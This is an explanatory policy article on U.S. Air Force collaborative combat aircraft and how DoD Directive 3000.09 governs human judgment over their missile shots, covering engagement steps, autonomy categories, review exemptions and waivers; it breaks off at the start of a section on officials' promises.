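# Human judgment over weapons release by collaborative combat aircraft under DoD Directive 3000.09

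## Armed uncrewed wingmen and the steps of an air-to-air shot

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), commonly called an uncrewed or "loyal" wingman, is an uncrewed, jet-powered military aircraft that flies with crewed fighters and takes direction from people. The U.S. Air Force has ordered two types into production, and each fired an air-to-air missile for the first time in 2026. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that such systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate for a pilot who is flying a fighter while directing two armed jets. Most disagreement about that level concerns which steps leading to a missile launch require a human decision.

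### Why the Air Force wants them

The Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because combat aircraft cost so much to develop, buy and operate. Officials have estimated that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). They also expect much of the training to happen in simulation, so the aircraft would fly less and need less upkeep. They envision using CCAs against China, whose long-range missiles and air defenses make it hard for American aircraft to control the sky. More aircraft could overwhelm those defenses, carry extra sensors and missiles forward, and take risks that would otherwise fall on pilots.

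General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force chief of staff, wants what he calls "affordable mass", MeriTalk reported. The January 2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service paper quotes him explaining in 2023 that with enough objects in the air, the enemy has to work out which ones are worth a missile.

The plan is for fighter pilots to direct CCAs alongside their other work, which puts some pressure on the human role. A CCA with its own full-time controller on the ground would still be cheap and would still spare a pilot's life. In 2023 an Air Force official described a notional fleet of 1,000 CCAs, which assumed two for each of about 500 advanced crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called the total a "planning assumption", and the service used it to think through organization, training ranges and maintenance. The figure of two per fighter was therefore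 chosen to size a force and wasn't derived from measuring how many armed aircraft one pilot can direct well, for which there is separate evidence.

The pilot of a crewed fighter gives the CCA a task, and software flies it. Most of the public demonstrations have used stand-ins for the real aircraft. On October 17, 2025, over the Nevada Test and Training Range, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to control an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-22 Pilot Controls 'CCA Surrogate' Drone from Cockpit*). The Air Force expects the F-22 to be the first fighter whose pilots direct CCAs in the air, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. In May 2026 an F-35 also sent commands to the MQ-20, but the F-35 was on the ground (AIN, 2026). In the demonstration closest to the planned ratio, at Eglin Air Force Base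 in Florida, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in an air combat training scenario (Hodges, *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*).

### The two aircraft and where the program stands

General Atomics and Anduril build Increment 1, the Air Force's first batch of CCAs. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A Vengeance, which descends from an experimental drone designed for endurance over speed and agility. Anduril makes the YFQ-44A Fury, a design it acquired in 2023 when it bought a smaller firm, Blue Force Technologies. The F stands for fighter, the Q for uncrewed and the Y for prototype; production aircraft drop the Y. The Vengeance first flew in August 2025, and the Fury had flown by October. An Air Force spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that weapons work on both aircraft so far centers on versions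 of the AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile (*CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*).

The Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is responsible for working out how to use the aircraft. It is part of Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's fighter forces for war. In the spring the unit ran an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The service's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) describes it as a shift toward operator-led experiments that inform tactics and procedures. In July the unit took the aircraft to Creech Air Force Base, also in Nevada, to practice working from dispersed locations instead of one large base, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026). Any settled practice for who gives a CCA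 which order, and in what words, will probably start with this unit.

The Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists the service's aims as more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Rogoway (2026) reported an interim goal of at least 500 Increment 1 aircraft by 2032 in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons Bay*. The service buys the mission software separately from the airframes, under a technical standard that the government owns, so that it can replace one without the other. Any account of what a CCA can do on its own therefore applies to a particular version of the software, and may be out of date a year later on the same aircraft.

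By September both types had flown alongside F-35s, but Anduril was still working toward a demonstration in which the crewed and uncrewed aircraft operate as a team, according to Newdick (2026), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*. The defense news site TWZ has also run a headline reporting that an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time. In November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft at long range, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

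The first large test with crewed fighters is Exercise Emerald Flag, in December 2026. In *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported on December 3 that flight trackers had spotted two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s leaving Creech and landing at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. They wrote as the aircraft arrived, before there were any results.

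### The two missile firings

The Fury was the first to fire a missile, in July, from a rail under its wing. The Vengeance followed in November over the China Lake range in California and became the first CCA to fire a missile from an internal weapons bay, as D'Urso (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*. Carrying the missile inside keeps the radar signature small, which could matter a good deal for an aircraft meant to fly ahead of the crewed fighters.

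In both tests, the aircraft fired an AIM-120 at a digital target, which existed only as data. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (Stassis, 2026) confirmed the digital target for the November shot. The July missile was inert, according to a spokesperson cited in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Since it flew, this presumably means that it carried no live warhead. A digital target is a sensible way to begin, but it limits what the tests can prove. They exercised the path from a command to a missile leaving the aircraft, but did not require any person or software to tell a real hostile jet from a real friendly one. Australia went further in December 2025, when its MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully engaged a jet-powered target drone with the same type of missile, according to *YFQ-44A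 Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026).

Who gave permission to fire is better documented for the July test than for the November shot. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, said that in July the aircraft took off, the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage the target, and the aircraft fired. In their statements, neither he nor the Air Force specified whether the operator was in a cockpit or at a ground station. Rogoway, reporting the November shot, did not identify who gave permission for it, but he quoted an Air Force release on the flights leading up to it, which had checked, among other things, that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely. In its July release, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the Air Force stated as a principle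 for the whole program that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator".

### One shot, from detection to assessment

In a hypothetical engagement, an F-22 has two CCAs flying some way ahead of it when two unknown aircraft approach from far beyond visual range, where the pilot can know them only through sensors. Eight steps have to happen before the pilot can call the fight over. Software could do nearly all of them, and people disagree about which ones a person should keep.

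A radar on one of the CCAs picks up an echo from the unidentified aircraft, or an infrared sensor picks up their heat, and software separates the signal from clutter and noise, as it does in a modern crewed fighter. The pilot influences detection indirectly, by deciding beforehand where to send the CCAs and whether to let them turn on their radars, since a transmitting radar gives away its own position.

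Software links successive detections, each only a dot, into a track, which estimates where an object is and where it is going. Data links pass the track between aircraft so that they all work from the same picture. The software can merge two jets flying close together into a single track, or create two tracks for one jet when two sensors report it slightly differently. A pilot might notice that something looks off, but the symbol on the pilot's screen already shows the software's conclusion. In the July firing, Lattice received a track that had been formed elsewhere.

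Human judgment can add the most at the identification step, although at these distances it also has the least evidence there. Friendly military aircraft automatically answer a coded radio challenge, so an answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Silence is weak evidence that it is hostile, because transponders break, crews switch them off, and airliners do not carry the military codes. Other clues include the shape of the radar echo, the radar signals the aircraft emits, the airfield it came from and the way it is flying. Software could weigh all of these and assign a label and a degree of confidence. A person could add facts the software did not have, such as a radio call ten minutes earlier about a damaged friendly jet returning without its electronics.

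Rules of engagement govern how much evidence a pilot needs before firing. These military orders set out when, where and against whom a unit may use force, and they can require a particular kind of identification first. Over North Vietnam, American crews often had to see an aircraft themselves before firing, so they could not use much of their missiles' range. Looser rules might let a unit treat as hostile any aircraft that comes from a certain direction and does not answer a challenge. A boundary on a map or a list of aircraft types is easy to put into software, but a phrase like "hostile intent" is much harder.

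Once unidentified aircraft are judged hostile, a person or software has to choose which aircraft will shoot. This is close to a pure calculation based on distance, angle, and the fuel and missiles each aircraft has left, so software should be good at it. The pilot may still have reasons that the calculation leaves out, such as wanting to save one CCA's missiles for a threat expected later. Lockheed Martin, in *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance*, advertises a touchscreen tablet with which a pilot in an F-35 or F-22 can direct several drones to engage enemies. This is a company's description of its own product, but it suggests that the pilot's part could amount to a few touches on a screen.

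The next step is engagement authorization, a person's permission to use a weapon against a target, a group of targets or a class of targets. Public discussion of this step mostly uses two phrases: "human in the loop", meaning a person must approve each engagement, and "human on the loop", meaning the system acts unless a person stops it. If the person does nothing, for example because they are distracted or the radio is jammed, the aircraft launches a missile only under the second arrangement. Directive 3000.09 uses neither phrase and sorts weapons mainly by whether an operator has selected the targets.

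The loop phrases also leave open how much a single approval covers. A pilot could approve one missile at one track, or approve an attack on both jets and let software decide which CCA fires at which jet, and when. Many people would call both pilots "in the loop", though the second delegates much more. Steps can also merge, as they did in the July test. By Shushnar's account, the operator "tasked the aircraft to engage the target", which both assigned the shooter and authorized the shot.

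Weapons release is the moment the missile leaves the aircraft. Before then, software checks that the target is within reach and that the missile can separate safely, and on the YFQ-42A the bay doors have to open. General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's critical major weapon programs, said of the July test that CCAs can run this sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". This can be consistent with the rule that a human decides on release, depending on what the parameters are. If they specify one track and immediate launch, the software does roughly what a trigger mechanism does, but if they cover anything hostile in an area for the next ten minutes, the software also selects the target and the time of launch. The Air Force's announcement does not define the parameters. Between permission and launch, the target may turn away or a friendly aircraft may cross behind it,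 so either the software has to detect the change or a person has to be able to call off the shot.

After release, an AIM-120 missile first flies toward the target's predicted position, corrects its course using updates that software sends over a data link, and turns on its own small radar near the end. A person who changes their mind could cut off the updates, which would make a miss more likely but not certain. A human on the loop can therefore veto a shot effectively until release, but has little power to stop it afterward. Wilsbach told Breaking Defense (2026) that the July missile "was tracking the target" but declined to go into detail. With no aircraft there to reflect a radar beam, the missile was presumably following data that the test team supplied.

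Last, someone has to assess the result. The track may vanish, break into pieces, or carry on as before. Software can report which of these happened and estimate the probability of a kill. If the target is still flying, the CCA may have another missile and a good position. It is unclear from the loop phrases whether the first permission covers a second shot or whether the pilot, who may by now be busy with the other intruder, has to give permission again.

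## What Directive 3000.09 requires and which wingmen need senior review

Under Directive 3000.09, software may carry out nearly all of the eight steps in an air-to-air shot. The Pentagon classifies a weapon mainly by who does the target selection, which the directive defines as the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. In the F-22 example, target selection is the decision that a particular aircraft is one to attack, and it falls somewhere between identification and engagement authorization. If a person makes that decision, the weapon is semi-autonomous and goes through the normal process for buying weapons. If software can make it, the weapon is autonomous and, unless an exemption applies, needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before it enters service.

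The current text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on January 25, 2023, and replaced a version from November 2012. President Trump ordered a rewrite on June 5, 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

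The directive covers weapons and excludes unarmed aircraft, even those flown largely by software. Adding an AIM-120 to a CCA that carried only sensors would bring it under the directive. The Congressional Research Service describes the CCA as an uncrewed weapon system and lists air-to-air combat among its possible missions, so the directive almost certainly applies to the armed version.

### The human judgment clause and the duties around it

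The clause on human judgment governs a weapon's design, so a CCA can satisfy it even if a pilot makes a poor decision. The clause mentions commanders as well as operators, so some of the judgment may come from an officer who approved the mission before takeoff. It also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so the Air Force cannot avoid the requirement by classifying the CCA as one. People disagree about how early and how broadly a person can exercise this judgment.

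The Pentagon kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it revised the directive in 2023. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), he called the phrase a centerpiece of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and thought changing it would have been very significant.

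The duties that surround the clause have more practical content. The screen and controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand. For example, they must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. They must also show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This should mean that an F-22 pilot with a tablet knows, before touching the symbol of an enemy aircraft, whether the CCA will fire at once, wait for a better position, or fire a second missile if the first one misses. The directive does not prescribe any of these behaviors.

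The Air Force must also test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The tests, together with training and tactics, must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete an engagement within the time and area the commander and operator intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. The 2012 directive required these measures to "ensure" such behavior, and Scharre regards the new wording as softer. The limit on area is new, since the 2012 text mentioned only time. Scharre takes it to mean that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without bounds on both. A CCA that a pilot sends after a target should therefore not still be chasing it across a border half an hour later, unless the pilot or commander intended that.

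The Pentagon does not expect zero failures. The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and rules out the interpretation that a weapon should be as safe as possible by never engaging anything. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains no figures, so it does not specify an acceptable rate of mistaken shots for a CCA.

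Each service must certify that its operators are trained to exercise appropriate levels of judgment and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The training must also cover the limits of the system's autonomy, including what an enemy might do to it. The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, which includes both a fighter pilot directing two CCAs and a ground controller with no other duties. Workload is not part of the definition, so any limit on a pilot's workload would have to come from the testing, the training, or an official's reading of "appropriate".

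These duties apply whether or not a weapon needs senior approval. Two other requirements also apply in either case: a legal review, which must address consistency with the law of war, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One of those principles requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

### Where semi-autonomous ends and autonomous begins

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system is operator-supervised if its operator can step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but this veto does not make it semi-autonomous.

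The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide the missile to its target. The operator only has to keep control over the decision to select the targets. The "pilot-defined parameters" that General White mentioned after the July test could therefore apply to a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon, depending on whether they specify particular aircraft.

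The semi-autonomous category also includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch. This matters for the AIM-120 because its operators cannot check what the missile's own radar detects. Such a missile qualifies if its operators use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the radar's view when it turns on. The same missile would not qualify if they fired it into crowded airspace without those precautions.

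The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) treats "semi-autonomous" as equivalent to "human in the loop". That phrase leaves open whether one approval can cover several aircraft. The directive allows this if the aircraft form a specific target group, which the Department of Defense defines as a discrete group, such as a particular flight (a small formation that operates together) of enemy aircraft. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a specific type, such as a particular model of aircraft.

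The 2012 directive used the term "target group" without defining it. Scharre reports that this caused considerable confusion, and he considers the new definition the most significant clarification in the revision. The definition matters because if "all enemy fighters of this model" could be a target group, a person could select targets that nobody had yet detected, and almost any autonomous weapon could qualify as semi-autonomous.

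### Four exemptions from senior review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon system from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided that they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend installations or vehicles with people in them against time-critical or saturation attacks, and that select only "materiel" targets. A saturation attack is one that sends more missiles or aircraft than the defenders can deal with individually.
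- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also by selecting only materiel targets.
- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as electronic jamming.

None of these covers a weapon that searches for enemy aircraft and selects its own targets, so such a weapon must pass the review. American policy does not prohibit it, contrary to a number of news reports, according to the Congressional Research Service. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision to reporters, also told them that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system, Breaking Defense reported.

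The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had three exemptions from senior review. The 2023 version added one for defending uncrewed vehicles and widened the one for defending people. To qualify for the latter, a supervised autonomous weapon previously had to be at the installation or on board the vehicle it defended, so people nearby could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now it can be elsewhere on the network. This matters for a CCA, which would defend an F-22 as a separate, uncrewed aircraft. The 2023 version also omits a 2012 sentence about what semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft may do after losing communications.

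Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change" and said the Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years anyway. His description seems right for the basic approach, but it may understate the change for armed uncrewed aircraft, because the most consequential new exemption applies to them.

### Five orders to a wingman

Suppose the F-22 pilot can give a CCA any of five orders. The table shows how the directive seems to treat each one, assuming software picks which attackers to target in both defensive cases.

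| Order | Who selects the targets | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot this one track | Pilot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoot that flight of four aircraft | Pilot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoot any fighter of a given type inside this box on the map for the next 15 minutes | Software | Autonomous | Yes, unless waived |
| Defend my aircraft against incoming attack | Software | Autonomous | Probably not, if an operator can intervene and the targets are materiel |
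| Defend yourself | Software | Autonomous | Probably not, on the same two conditions |

The order to shoot one track is the easiest to classify. It is semi-autonomous because the pilot has selected an individual target, even though software found the aircraft, labeled it hostile and will time the launch. The classification is the same whether the pilot studied the evidence for a minute or tapped the symbol immediately. Only the directive's human judgment clause and its requirements for training and interfaces bear on how carefully the pilot decides.

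The directive lists a particular flight of enemy aircraft as an example of a specific target group, so the order to shoot a flight of four is also semi-autonomous. Software can decide which of the four to shoot first and when. The classification is harder if the flight breaks up. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a similar case on the ground, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and the article suggests that this would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order.

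Aircraft scatter much faster than tanks. Two jets that turn directly away from each other at 900 kilometers an hour are 30 kilometers apart after a minute. If the CCA has tracked all four continuously, each is still an aircraft that the pilot selected, and it seems reasonable to treat the order as still in force. But if the software loses one and then detects an aircraft nearby, it has to determine whether this is the one it lost. The directive allows software to identify potential targets but not to select them, and this step seems to involve some of both. The system must also get more input from the operator when an engagement can no longer go as intended, which suggests that a careful design would show the pilot the new track.

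A wingman carrying out an order to shoot any fighter of a given type is acting autonomously, because the directive expressly excludes types from the definition of a target group. The box and the 15-minute limit help satisfy the rule that engagements stay within an intended time and area, and reviewers would presumably look for them, but they do not turn a type into a discrete group. The box may well be empty when the pilot gives the order, and then the pilot cannot have selected anything in it. A veto would not exempt the wingman from senior review either, because the exemptions for operator-supervised weapons cover only defense.

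This distinction can be quite small in practice. If four fighters of that type are already on the pilot's screen, and the pilot designates those four instead of the type, the order becomes semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the particular aircraft. The missiles might hit the same aircraft at the same moment under either order. But if the pilot had designated the type, a fifth fighter that entered the box would also have been a valid target, though it perhaps belonged to a neutral country that flies the same model.

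#### Whether a crewed enemy aircraft is "materiel"

A CCA ordered to defend the F-22 is semi-autonomous if the pilot points out the attacker. If software picks the attacker, the CCA is autonomous and can skip senior review only under the exemption for defending vehicles with people on board. That exemption covers only materiel targets. An incoming missile is materiel, but the fighter launching the missiles may be a better target. That fighter probably has a pilot, so it may not qualify.

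The directive relies on the military's standard definition of materiel, all items needed to equip, operate, maintain and support military activities. That includes a fighter jet but not its pilot. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, raised the problem of equipment with people inside in an interview with Breaking Defense soon after the revision. He imagined a robot dog with a cannon that encounters an enemy tank formation and can defend itself as long as it does not target humans. Tanks usually have people inside, and Kallenborn saw "a lot of vagueness there".

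"Materiel" is probably best read to include crewed aircraft. The 2012 text exempted defensive weapons "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", and Scharre believes that the Pentagon simplified the language without changing the substance. He lists aircraft, along with vehicles, rockets and missiles, among the objects that these weapons may select. This reading also fits the purpose of the exemption, which accommodates systems such as the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. These defend against aircraft as well as missiles, and if having a person on board took an aircraft out of the category, a large part of their use would need senior review. On this reading, the restriction applies to what the software selects as a target and does not protect people inside that target. The directive does not say so outright, however, and a reviewer could read "materiel" more narrowly.

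#### How far "defending" stretches

The exemption for protecting a crewed aircraft also requires that the defense be "local" and that it intercept an attempted attack that is time-critical or a saturation attack. A CCA would have a good claim to meet these conditions if it shot at a fighter that was closing on the F-22 and about to launch, but not if it attacked a distant patrol because the patrol might become a threat in ten minutes. Many cases fall in between, and the directive does not specify a distance or a time.

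Those conditions do not apply to a CCA that defends itself. The exemption requires only that the weapon be operator-supervised, select materiel targets, and be defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operational deployment. Scharre found the omission interesting. A CCA therefore seems to have more freedom to protect itself, or another CCA, than to protect the person in the F-22. The directive gives no reason for the difference.

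Kallenborn thought the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could pass as a defense of the drone. His point applies especially to CCAs, which the Air Force means to send ahead of its fighters, because any enemy fighter within missile range threatens a CCA flying toward it. If self-defense is defined broadly enough, ordering a CCA to fly into the box and defend itself could have much the same effect as ordering it to shoot any fighter in the box, but without senior review.

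The exemption is limited by how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon, and an official who approved a plan like that one would have to describe hunting as defending. Commanders in the field also have to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in ways that fall outside the exemptions without specific approval. But these limits only help if somebody in the Pentagon interprets "defending" more strictly than the plain wording requires, and no published guidance gives a stricter interpretation.

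Both defensive orders also need an operator who can intervene in time. With an air-to-air missile, that in effect means intervening before release. A supervised CCA would therefore have to show the pilot what it was about to shoot and allow enough time for a veto. The directive does not specify how long. If an enemy missile will arrive before the pilot can understand the display, the CCA probably cannot both remain supervised and defend against the missile.

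### Why a software mode can matter even if nobody uses it

The Pentagon approves weapon systems rather than individual orders, so all of an aircraft's modes count. If the Air Force installs a mode in which a CCA can shoot any fighter of a given type, the aircraft loses the semi-autonomous exemption, even if its pilots only ever designate one track at a time. The exemption applies only to systems "without any modes of operation in which they are intended to function" autonomously. Scharre notes that this language is new and that many existing weapons, including Aegis and Patriot, have several modes with different levels of autonomy.

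A CCA whose only autonomous modes were defensive would not qualify as purely semi-autonomous, but each of its uses would fall under an exemption. On the natural reading, it would need no senior review, because the requirement exempts systems whose intended uses fall within the listed policies.

The word "intended" leaves some room for argument. Just Security discusses Anduril's Altius drones, which could plausibly count as autonomous weapons by some measures, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. The article concludes that procedure and design together make a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. The Air Force could argue the same about a CCA whose software could select targets but had that function locked, but the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do once activated.

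The directive's one-page flow chart leaves some doubt about whether a system needs review if its developer has built an autonomous mode but promises not to use it. The chart's first question is whether the system is covered by an earlier approval or is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". If the answer is yes, the program goes straight to normal acquisition. The developer might answer yes, but would find that answer harder to justify under the main text's wording about modes. Presumably the main text prevails, since the chart is only there to help people work out whether they need a review.

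This is more pressing for CCAs than for most weapons because the U.S. Air Force wants to update their software quickly and move it between different types of aircraft. Under the directive, a non-autonomous weapon that becomes autonomous through a modification needs senior review unless it is exempt. Lawfare emphasizes that this applies even if the weapon has been in use for years. A CCA could therefore enter service as a semi-autonomous weapon without senior review, then need it several years later because of a software update that didn't visibly change the aircraft.

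An approved weapon needs a new review before development and another before fielding if the Pentagon modifies it so that its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, and the modified weapon falls outside the scope of the approval. A CCA would need new reviews often if officials wrote its first approval narrowly, but with a broad approval they would be approving software they had not seen.

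### The two approvals and the waiver

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the approval before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the one before fielding. A working group from across the Pentagon, including lawyers and testers, supports the officials and can advise a service on whether a weapon needs the review. According to Scharre, it was unclear under the old directive even whom to ask.

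The approval before development is mostly about the design and the plans. The officials have to verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". This phrase, new in 2023, could be important for the CCA. If the Air Force plans for a fighter pilot to direct the aircraft, the officials should be assessing it with a fighter pilot in mind, and a demonstration with a full-time controller on the ground would not be enough. They also have to verify that:

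- the weapon can keep its engagements within the intended time and area;
- its way of selecting and engaging targets takes account of the risk to things that are not targets;
- the design addresses failures, tampering and cyberattack;
- plans exist for realistic testing and for following the AI principles; and
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

Before fielding, the officials need evidence that the controls, training and tactics have allowed appropriate judgment in practice. Testing must assess performance under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and show that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The service must have a way to monitor for changes in the environment, the data or the way people use the weapon that could cause failures. Lawyers must complete a full legal review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old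 Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* described the earlier version of this process as "incredibly rigorous", which is also a fair description of the current version on paper.

The deputy secretary of defense can, however, waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or put a time limit on a waiver. The 2012 version named three officials, joined by "and", who could request a waiver, and the waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 version joins the officials with "or", so any one of them can apparently request a waiver alone, and its waiver provision no longer mentions the legal review. Dropping the legal review from the provision may have little effect, because a separate part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover, requires the services to conduct legal reviews of all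 these weapons. The waiver does not cover the human judgment clause either. A CCA that skipped the senior review would still need a design that allows appropriate judgment, but the senior officials would not have checked that design.

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver in writing within 30 days. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The requirement also applies to any successor to the directive.

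According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier defense acts require the secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to send them a comprehensive report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 added legal reviews to that report. But a decision that a CCA is semi-autonomous, or that its autonomous modes are defensive, is not a waiver, so Congress would not learn from the 30-day notice about the decision most likely to keep a CCA out of review.

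### Whether any CCA has been through the review

No CCA is publicly known to have undergone senior review or received a waiver. This is only weak evidence that none has, because the Pentagon stopped discussing reviews and waivers. In March 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense inferred that either no program had met the conditions or any that did had received a waiver. In January 2023, civil society groups asked whether the Pentagon had reviewed any weapons, and an official replied that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems", Human Rights Watch (2023) reported.

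DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes several more attempts that year to find out about the reviews. Horowitz would not comment on any particular weapon. In August a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told the outlet "We have started that process", and added that it was classified. In September a spokesperson also declined to discuss particular weapons and did not explain why. At least one weapon was therefore probably under review by the summer of 2023, but there is no indication that it was a CCA.

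The Air Force's public position suggests that it considers the CCA semi-autonomous. If the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", as the service stated in July 2026, and the operator chooses particular targets, the CCA does not need senior review. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* also describes flights with mission software from RTX Collins and Shield AI as "semi-autonomous". But that announcement is about flying, and companies and press offices use the word loosely, so it would be a mistake to treat the description as a ruling under the directive.

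The directive makes the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment responsible for guidance that requires programs to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, before formal development and again before fielding, regardless of how the Pentagon is buying it. Scharre compares this to a new box that programs have to check. The Pentagon should therefore eventually have an approval, a waiver or a documented exemption for each type of CCA. It has not published which of the three applies, although doing so would reveal little about how the aircraft fights.

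In 2023, a CCA might have had none of these documents because the program was at too early a stage. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology, the stage of laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. Breaking Defense gave the CCA as an example of a program still at that stage. The program has since moved beyond it. Defense Daily reported that in April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril for a phase called technology maturation and risk reduction. The program has now entered engineering and manufacturing development, and the production contracts followed in June 2026.

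Under the directive, formal development begins at Milestone B for the largest programs, the decision that opens engineering and manufacturing development, and after the preliminary design review at the end of technology maturation for others. The CCA has almost certainly passed this point by either definition. If its design at the time included an autonomous attack mode that the Air Force intended to use, the Air Force should already have the first approval or a waiver. Otherwise, it would need one of these before starting formal development of such a mode.

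The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, rather than for testing, exercises or experiments. The Experimental Operations Unit's flights and Exercise Emerald Flag do not count as fielding. So even if the CCA needs senior review, the officials who must approve it before fielding may still have time to do so.

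## The Air Force view that a person will authorize each lethal shot

Directive 3000.09 would let the Air Force field a CCA that selects its own targets, as long as the aircraft passes senior review or selects them only in defense. Since 2022, Air Force officials have made a stricter promise that a person will authorize the CCA's lethal shots. Their wording varies, however, and some versions commit the Air Force to less than others. Requiring approval for every shot prevents the aircraft from firing until a person agrees, while supervision only requires that someone be watching and able to stop it. Some officials have promised little more than accountability, meaning that a person will answer for the result, whether or not that person looked at the target.

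### What officials have promised since 2022

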